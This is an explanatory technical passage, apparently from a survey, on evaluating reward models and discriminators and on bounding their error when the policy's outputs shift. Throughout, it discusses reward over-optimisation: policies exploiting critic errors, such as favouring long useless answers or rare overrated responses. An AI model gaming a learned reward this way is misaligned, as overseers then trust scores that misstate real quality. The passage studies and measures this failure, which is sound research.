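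In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied the first policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More training improved the first policy but worsened the new policies trained against the frozen critic. The researchers hypothesise that with 8 million steps, the comparisons came mostly from clips of good running, so the critic had little data on the poor movements a new policy makes at first. Longer training had no clear effect in their simpler environments.

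One experiment used a world of two rooms in which the policy earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy rarely visited the outer room, and the critic sometimes scored places there too highly. Some new policies did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward.

A held-out test would miss these failures because its comparisons come from the same behaviour as the training comparisons. Suppose 98% of them involve good movements, on which the critic is wrong 2% of the time, and 2% involve poor movements, on which it is wrong half the time. Its held-out error is then about 3%, but its error is 50% on a new policy that makes only poor movements. The first policy's success does not reveal the problem either, because earlier versions of the critic had already trained that policy to move well, so the final version never had to guide it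 through the early stages.

### Does held-out accuracy predict the policy's quality?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, and let each in turn serve as the gold model for the others. They optimised policies against the other models as proxies, and measured each policy's gain in gold score as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold score directly. Proxies with higher accuracy (one minus the disagreement rate that a held-out test certifies) generally did better, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

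Accuracy predicted the results of best-of-$n$ better than those of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Testing the proxies on the policy's own responses did not consistently improve the predictions, and the quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs contained a very good response and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy towards responses with high gold scores.

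Several groups have since compared benchmark scores with the quality of trained policies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. *R-Align* (2026) compared the accuracy of a judge's verdicts with a score that also considers its written reasons. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models capture individual users' preferences.

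| Study | Measure of the critic | Optimisation method | Correlation with policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy on RewardBench | Best-of-$n$ | 0.75 (rank) |
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy on RewardBench | PPO | 0.61 (rank) |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Existing multilingual benchmark | Reinforcement learning | $r^2$ below 0.1 |
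| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Its own cultural benchmark | Reinforcement learning | $r^2$ above 0.6 |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy of verdicts | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| *R-Align* | Verdicts and reasons | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Two existing benchmarks | PPO | 0.03 and 0.14 (rank) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Its own benchmark | PPO | 0.37 (rank) |

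Each of the three later papers proposes a new measure and reports that it predicts better than existing ones, so independent tests would be more convincing. *R-Align* also calculates its low figure for verdicts from judges whose accuracies all lie between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that tends to weaken any correlation.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy can identify poor critics but can't distinguish adequate ones from good ones. PPO produced similarly good policies with reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark. Quality dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on different prompts. When the base models differed, even top-scoring reward models often failed to help.

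In some experiments, training with the more accurate critic produced the worse policy. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size than judges that answered directly. But policies trained with the reasoning judges had lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings, with an average difference of 126 Elo points across all eight. Among successive versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. By the end of another run, the policy trained with a judge of about 83% accuracy had a gold rating of 501. The policy trained with the same model before it had any training as a judge, when its accuracy was about 60%, had a rating of 542.

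These comparisons depend on the gold model, which also answers without reasoning and may be biased towards policies trained by similar judges. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare the resulting stories, and it chose those from the direct-answer group in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of that group's stories began with the same line, so a high gold rating did not mean the writing was varied.

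### Accuracy ignores the size of score differences

Accuracy can mislead partly because it measures only whether the critic ranks responses correctly. Policy-gradient methods raise or lower a response's probability according to how far its score lies from the average. If all the likely responses get nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes, even if the critic ranks them perfectly.

Reward variance is the variance of the critic's score over the initial policy's responses to a prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts.

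Suppose a policy gives two responses, A and B, with equal probability, and almost never gives a third, C. One critic scores them 1, 0.99 and 0, and another scores them 1, 0.01 and 0. Both critics rank the responses correctly, and their scores span the same range. But the variance of the first critic's scores is 0.000025 and that of the second's is 0.245, so the lower bound on training time is about 21 times larger for the first critic.

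They also prove that training against a perfectly accurate critic can be arbitrarily slow, while training against an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. The inaccurate critic scores one good response far above the rest but ranks the others in the wrong order. The proof assumes that each response has its own adjustable parameter, which is not true of a language model.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other sources. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order, which kept it perfectly accurate but gave it the lowest variance (0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others). Training on it raised the gold score more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the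 gold score more than training on the gold score itself, which had a variance of 0.256.

After one epoch, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, $-0.28$ with accuracy on the policy's own responses and $-0.51$ with accuracy on other responses. The artificial sixth model strongly affects the $-0.28$ figure. Among the five ordinary models, accuracy on the policy's own responses gives exactly the same ranking as variance, but accuracy on other responses was lowest (63%) for the model with the highest variance and highest (76%) for the model with the lowest variance.

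A high-variance critic trains a policy faster, but this advantage may not last. In longer runs, the gold score levelled off sooner with the proxies than with the gold reward, and could then fall. Variance depends on the policy as well as the critic, so a critic that trains one policy quickly may train another slowly. In a further experiment with public reward models, the best reward model differed between initial policies. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate critic is always optimal for it.

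### How pessimistic is the coverage bound?

The coverage bound multiplies the critic's root mean square error by the coverage coefficient $C$. For best-of-$n$, $C$ rises nearly eightfold, from 22 at $n = 1{,}000$ to 173 at $n = 60{,}000$. Over the same range, $\beta d^2$, the term that lowers the gold score in Gao and colleagues' fitted formula, grows only 1.7-fold, because it is proportional to the KL divergence while the bound grows exponentially with it.

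A simple model shows how large the difference can be. In it, gold scores have a standard normal distribution, and the critic's errors are independent of them and normal with standard deviation 0.5. The table gives the critic's average error on the response it selects.

| $n$ | Actual error | Limit from $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ | Limit from coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 11 |
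| 60,000 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 87 |

The middle limit is much closer because it assumes light-tailed errors, while the coverage bound also covers critics whose errors are all concentrated in the few responses they score highest. Real critics do worse than this simple model, in which the gold score never falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold score fell gradually, which is still far from that extreme case.

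In reinforcement learning, $C$ is hard to compute, but Jensen's inequality shows that it is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the root mean square error is 0.1, the bound becomes vacuous by the time the KL divergence reaches 4.6 nats, or earlier, whether or not the policy is still improving.

The earlier example of region $A$ is an error-regret mismatch, a term Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. According to a post about the work, *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, their analysis is worst-case and deep learning often does better. It is still unknown how many practical failures this mismatch causes.

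Worst-case caution is more justified when a new policy starts far from the critic's data. In the movement example, the new policy's coverage coefficient is 7.1 and the critic's root mean square error is 0.17, so the coverage bound is vacuous. The actual error rate is 50%, no better than guessing. In the two-room world, some new policies earned almost nothing.

A low bound can also be too reassuring, because the bound does not account for training speed. A critic identical to the gold model has no error, so the bound is zero for every policy. But in Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on the gold score was at first slower than training on an imperfect proxy.

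## What can extend a guarantee to shifted data?

A guarantee can extend to shifted data if an engineer collects new labels, limits the shift, or assumes something about how the new data relate to the old. Collecting new labels is the most dependable option, but each new guarantee covers only one version of the generator. The other options need fewer labels but rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

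### Reweighting the old examples

Suppose raters have marked $n$ responses from an old distribution $\mathcal D$ as acceptable or not, and the engineer wants to know how often a critic would predict the wrong verdict on a new distribution $\mathcal D'$. Importance weighting counts each old response in proportion to how much more common it is under $\mathcal D'$. With the density ratio $w = \mathcal D'/\mathcal D$,

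$$R_{\mathcal D'}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[w\,\ell], \qquad \hat R_w(f) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(z_i)\,\ell(f,z_i).$$

For losses in $[0,1]$, the variance of this estimate is at most $C^2/n$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. Because the weighted losses are never negative, a short exponential-moment argument gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\mathcal D'}(f) \le \hat R_w(f) + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

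Roughly, $n$ examples from the old distribution give as strong a guarantee as $n/C^2$ examples from the new one. For best-of-64 selection, $C = 5.7$, so 10,000 rated responses are equivalent to about 310 from the new distribution, and the margin at $\delta = 0.05$ is 0.14.

The method needs overlap, meaning that every output that can occur under $\mathcal D'$ can also occur under $\mathcal D$. It does almost as badly when outputs that are common under $\mathcal D'$ are possible but very rare under $\mathcal D$. For the policy confined to region $A$, which had probability 0.001 under $\mathcal D$, the margin is 0.77. If $A$ had probability one in a million, 10,000 examples from $\mathcal D$ would almost certainly include none from $A$, and the weighted error would be 0 however badly the critic did there.

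For a language model, the importance weights are easy to compute when the prompts stay the same, because both the old and new policies give the probability of any response. The weights are also very uneven. $C^2$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so after a shift of 10 nats it exceeds 22,000, which makes 10,000 old examples worth less than one new example.

If the weights depend only on the output, the method also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of outputs changes but a given output would get the same label as before. This assumption is reasonable for raters who keep following the same instructions. The assumption fails for a discriminator, because an image that the updated generator produces more often is now more likely to be generated rather than real. But the engineer can draw new images from the updated generator, and these need no human labelling because they are known to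 be generated. Importance weighting is therefore mainly useful for critics that need human labels.

### When the weights are learned

If the mix of prompts changes, nobody knows the density ratio of new to old data. A common way to estimate it is to train a discriminator on equal numbers of old and new examples, then weight each example by the discriminator's odds that it is new. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much existing work assumes the ratio is bounded or known exactly.

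Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, include the error in the weights in their bound. They train a network $r$ to approximate $w$ and force it to satisfy identities that the true ratio obeys, such as having mean 1 under $\mathcal D$. If $r$ comes from separate data and the weighted loss stays in $[0,1]$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every posterior $\rho$ over predictors satisfies

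$$R_{\mathcal D'}(\rho) \le \hat R_r(\rho) + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}|w-r| + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln n+2}{2n-1}}.$$

More labelled examples shrink the last term but not the middle one, which is unobservable because $w$ is unknown. Large weights also increase the last term. If weights run up to 5, the engineer has to divide the loss by 5 before applying the theorem and multiply the result by 5 afterwards. With 10,000 examples, a KL divergence of 20 nats and $\delta = 0.05$, this raises the last term from 0.041 to 0.21.

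They also prove an anytime version, which holds for all sample sizes above a minimum at once, so an engineer can look at the results and decide when to stop. They tested both versions on ordinary classifiers, using bank marketing records from earlier and later months and income data from five pairs of US states. They ran each of the six splits ten times, with weights clipped at 5.

The fixed-size bound held, meaning it was at or above the measured error, in every run on three splits. On the other three splits it held in 40%, 30% and none of the runs, and the share of positive labels had changed by 0.06, 0.14 and 0.42 respectively. Enabe and Provasi conclude that the relation between inputs and labels had changed, which violates the covariate shift assumption. This is plausible, but the label shares alone don't prove it, because a change in the inputs alone can also change them. Poor weights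 or the clipping could also have caused the failures. The anytime bound did better on some splits, partly because it is looser, but on the bank data it held in only 2.5% of the combinations of run and sample size.

Another possible assumption is target shift, where the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs for each label does not, so the density ratio depends only on the label. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) develops finite-sample theory for estimating that ratio when the labels are continuous. The engineer has to know which kind of shift has occurred, and some changes fit neither assumption. For example, a stricter group of raters gives the same responses different labels and also changes which responses count as acceptable.

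### Bounds from domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of predictors that learn from labelled data in one setting and work in another where only unlabelled data are available. Its best-known inequality is due to Ben-David and co-authors, who published a first version in 2007. In its later form, for a class $\mathcal H$ of yes-or-no critics,

$$R_{\mathcal D'}(f) \le R_{\mathcal D}(f) + \Delta + \lambda.$$

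$\Delta$ is the discrepancy: the largest change, over all pairs of critics in $\mathcal H$, in how often the two disagree when the data move from $\mathcal D$ to $\mathcal D'$. $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $R_{\mathcal D}(h) + R_{\mathcal D'}(h)$ that any single critic in $\mathcal H$ attains. The proof compares $f$ with that best joint critic $h^*$:

1. On the new data, $f$ errs only where $h^*$ errs or where the two disagree, so $R_{\mathcal D'}(f) \le R_{\mathcal D'}(h^*) + \Pr_{\mathcal D'}(f\ne h^*)$.
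2. Moving the disagreement back to the old data costs at most $\Delta$.
3. On the old data, $f$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them errs, so $\Pr_{\mathcal D}(f\ne h^*) \le R_{\mathcal D}(f) + R_{\mathcal D}(h^*)$. Adding up gives the inequality.

With a certified error of 0.312, a discrepancy of 0.08 and $\lambda = 0.05$, the error on the new data is at most 0.442. Estimating the discrepancy requires no labels, but it is a supremum over pairs of networks, so gradient descent may find a value that is too low. $\lambda$ is harder to estimate because doing so requires labels from the new data.

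Later impossibility results by Ben-David and other co-authors show that the inequality needs both terms to be small, even under covariate shift. For example, the old data could again be the even integers up to 1,000 and the new data the odd ones, with critics that compare their input with a threshold. The discrepancy is then at most 0.002. If even numbers above 500 have the label 1 and the other even numbers have the label 0, the odd numbers might follow the same rule or the opposite one. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no number occurs in both sets. A critic with no errors on the even numbers could therefore be right on almost every odd number or wrong on almost every one, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal which. $\lambda$ is close to 0 if the odd numbers follow the same rule and close to 1 if they follow the opposite one.

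A small $\lambda$ is not enough by itself either. If $\mathcal H$ contains every possible labelling, $\lambda$ is 0 whenever covariate shift holds and the labels are deterministic, but labels for the even numbers still give no information about labels for the odd ones.

Germain and co-authors replaced the supremum with a quantity that depends on the posterior. Draw two critics independently from $\rho$. Let $d$ be the probability that they disagree on an example and $e$ the probability that both are wrong. In a two-class problem, exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree, so the average error is exactly $d/2 + e$. Their 2013 bound, before sampling error, follows at once:

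$$R_{\mathcal D'}(\rho) \le R_{\mathcal D}(\rho) + \tfrac12\,|d_{\mathcal D'} - d_{\mathcal D}| + |e_{\mathcal D'} - e_{\mathcal D}|.$$

The engineer can measure disagreement on both datasets without labels, but measuring the change in joint error requires labels from the new data. Their 2016 version avoids needing those labels by assuming that the density ratio of new to old data is at most $\beta$, which gives $R_{\mathcal D'}(\rho) \le d_{\mathcal D'}/2 + \beta\, e_{\mathcal D}$. If two draws from $\rho$ disagree on 20% of new examples, both are wrong on 3% of old ones, and $\beta = 4$, the error on the new data is at most 0.22.

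### What happens when someone computes these bounds

Breitholtz and Johansson (2022), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 papers with bounds of this kind and found none that computed its whole bound. They computed four bounds for networks of three architectures. They took two from Germain and co-authors and adapted the other two to PAC-Bayes.

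| Bound | How it accounts for the shift | Weakness in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (Germain, 2013) | Adds changes in disagreement and joint error | Needs labels from the new data |
| Multiplicative (Germain, 2016) | Multiplies joint error by the largest density ratio | Applies the worst ratio to every error |
| Kernel distance | Adds an IPM between old and new inputs | Large distance between raw images, which training cannot reduce |
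| Importance weighting | Weights each old example by its own ratio | Needs accurate weights |

Four bounds were tested on two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by design. One task mixed plain handwritten digits with digits on photographic backgrounds, in proportions that varied with the digit. The other mixed chest X-rays from two collections. The largest density ratio was about 11 in both. With priors chosen without using any data, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks.

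Data-dependent priors made some of them non-vacuous. Breitholtz and Johansson centred the prior on a network trained for one epoch on part of the labelled data. The gain is easy to see in their importance-weighted bound, which holds for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance:

$$R_{\mathcal D'}(\rho) \le \frac{\hat R_w(\rho)}{\gamma} + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)n}.$$

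Suppose the weighted error is 0.10, the KL divergence is 200 nats, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. At the best $\gamma$, the bound is 0.19 without shift and 0.63 with $\beta = 11$, because the shift multiplies the KL term by 11. If a prior trained on half the data reduces the divergence to 20 nats, the bound on the remaining 5,000 examples is 0.26, still with $\beta = 11$.

The additive bound was the tightest in the tests, but only because it used labels from the new data. The importance-weighted bound was nearly as tight, and was the tightest an engineer could compute without those labels. Under overlap and covariate shift, the weighted error equals the error on the new data on average, so the bound doesn't need a worst-case comparison between the two datasets, which would loosen it. The bounds were lowest early in training, when the posterior was still close to the prior. At that point,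 the importance-weighted bound is little more than a reweighted held-out test.

Its good result depends on exact weights, which Breitholtz and Johansson knew because they had mixed the data themselves. They warn that even small errors in the weights could change the bound substantially. None of the bounds was lowest when the network did best on the new data, so they could not be used to decide when to stop training.

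### A fresh test in every round

Retraining the critic on the generator's current outputs removes the need for any of these assumptions, provided that the engineer also tests it on current outputs. Suppose training runs for $K$ rounds. In each round, the engineer retrains the critic, freezes it, and measures its error on $n$ new labelled examples. To be within $t$ of the true error in both directions and in all rounds, with overall confidence $1-\delta$, each round gets a failure probability of $\delta/K$. The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which Tang and colleagues also use for sampling prompts, then requires

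$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For a tolerance of 0.02 and 95% confidence, one round needs about 4,610 examples. Twenty rounds need about 8,360 each, or 167,000 in total. Splitting the 5% failure probability across the rounds less than doubles the number of examples per round, so most of the increase comes from labelling new data twenty times.

If the number of rounds is not known in advance, round $k$ can get $\delta/(k(k+1))$, since these shares sum to $\delta$ over infinitely many rounds. The first round then needs about 5,480 examples and the twentieth about 12,160.

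Retesting a discriminator takes much less human work than retesting a reward model, for which people have to judge the new policy's responses each time. The generator produces half of the discriminator's 8,360 test examples. The other half are held-out photographs, which can be reused in every round as long as no test result influences how the networks train.

Each certificate covers only that round's generator, but limiting the size of the next update can extend it to the next generator. Suppose a reward model disagrees with raters on 10% of test pairs, so that its true disagreement rate is at most 12%, and the policy then moves by 0.01 nats per response. A pair of independent responses moves by 0.02 nats, so the coin-divergence bound limits the new disagreement rate to about 19%. At 1 nat per response, the limit would be about 98%.

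### Retrained critics for language models

Researchers have tested retraining in experiments much more than they have proved guarantees for it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. In each round, they collected the gold model's preferences between the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, retrained a small reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

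After one round of training, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between the learned and gold scores had narrowed. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained under every method tried. Training the reward model on preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its initial weights in every round was the most robust choice, because an over-optimised policy was hard to repair, even with a better reward model.

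In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) retrained the critic at every step. They trained a small student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its text, since they had no access to its probabilities. The critic was a discriminator that learned to score GPT-5-Chat's response to a prompt above the student's, and the student was trained to raise its own score.

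Ye and colleagues also tried training the discriminator against a fixed student and then freezing it. After about 300 steps, a new student trained against it was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. With a retrained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, a score of 52.1, compared with 50.0 before training, 50.6 after ordinary imitation of the teacher's text, and 51.7 for the teacher. Ye and colleagues chose checkpoints by GPT-4o score, which may inflate the results, but human raters also preferred their method in almost all comparisons.

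A problem with retraining the critic is that the reward changes whenever the student does. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible score for a response is the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. If the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the student does the reverse, A should score 2.77 higher than B. Once the student matches the teacher, A and B should score the same.

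To steady the reward, the researchers filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons saved from the last 16 or so steps. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training on current responses only, for two students and three judges. The old comparisons also bias the score, since they no longer describe the current student. A theorem in the paper shows that reusing them is worthwhile if it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias. The researchers assume this condition holds and do not measure it.

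Their measurements also show how quickly a guarantee can fail. Before each discriminator update, they checked its accuracy on the current student's responses. When the discriminator was trained only on current responses, its accuracy averaged 0.894 over 748 updates but fell below 0.5 six times, with a low of 0.414. When saved comparisons were included, accuracy fell below 0.5 once, to 0.461. These figures come from a single run in which the students differed as well as the discriminators.

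An accurate critic is also not enough to train the student well, because the spacing of the scores matters as well as their order. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) argues that turning the scores into a training signal becomes the main difficulty once a retrained critic replaces feedback from the teacher.

### Limiting the policy with a KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, and therefore how much a certified error can grow. For scores in $[0,1]$, the policy that maximises its average score minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the initial policy has a divergence of at most the smaller of $1/(8\beta^2)$ and $1/\beta$ nats. With $\beta = 2$ the limit is 0.03 nats, and an average error of 0.10 can rise only to 0.18, but the average score can also rise by at most 0.125.

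Penalties used in practice are far weaker. Wolf and colleagues used $\beta = 0.0001$, for which this argument would allow 10,000 nats. A penalty this weak may steady training, but it gives no useful guarantee about the critic. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, which is consistent with this, since the penalty limits the distance but does not make the critic more accurate within that limit.

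### Pessimistic scores and ensembles

A pessimistic method lowers the score of any response about which the critic might be wrong. Suppose that the learned reward $\hat r$ differs from the true reward $r^*$ by at most $b(x,y)$ on every prompt $x$ and response $y$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the average of $\hat r - b$. Then for every other policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\, r^* \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\, r^* - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\, b.$$

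This holds because $\hat r - b$ never exceeds the true reward and never falls more than $2b$ below it. The guarantee now depends on the critic's uncertainty about the responses of a good comparison policy $\pi$, which may resemble the training data, rather than on its uncertainty about the strange responses that optimisation might find.

In the example with region $A$, if $b$ is 1 inside $A$ and 0.05 elsewhere, responses in $A$ score 0 and all others score 0.45, so the policy stays out of $A$. But $b$ is hard to know, because a held-out test bounds the average error, which is 0.001 here, and does little to help find the rare responses on which the error is 1.

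Engineers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. They can then subtract a multiple of the disagreement from the average score, or use the lowest score any model gives. Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds by averaging their scores and by taking the lowest. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both methods did much better, and by the fourth round they performed almost as well as a single model trained on all the data.

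Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. Merging them leaves only one to run, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists merging among the recent remedies for over-optimisation. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the models' weights into one network worked about as well as averaging their scores.

Ensembles help only with errors that the members do not share. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the average of $k$ members has an error with variance

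$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

With $c = 0.5$, five members reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than half. Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of taking the lowest score. Suppose each of five members overrates 10% of bad responses. If their mistakes were independent, all five would overrate only one bad response in 100,000. If half of each member's mistakes have a common cause, all five overrate at least 5% of bad responses, and optimising a policy for the lowest score pushes it towards those responses.

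Ensemble members can easily share errors, because they usually learn from the same preferences and often start from the same pretrained model. If the data lead one member to reward length, they can do the same to the others, and all will give a long, useless answer a high score. Their low disagreement then makes the score look reliable where it is most wrong. Using different data and a different base model for each member makes shared errors less likely, but detecting those that remain requires human judgements of the policy's own responses.
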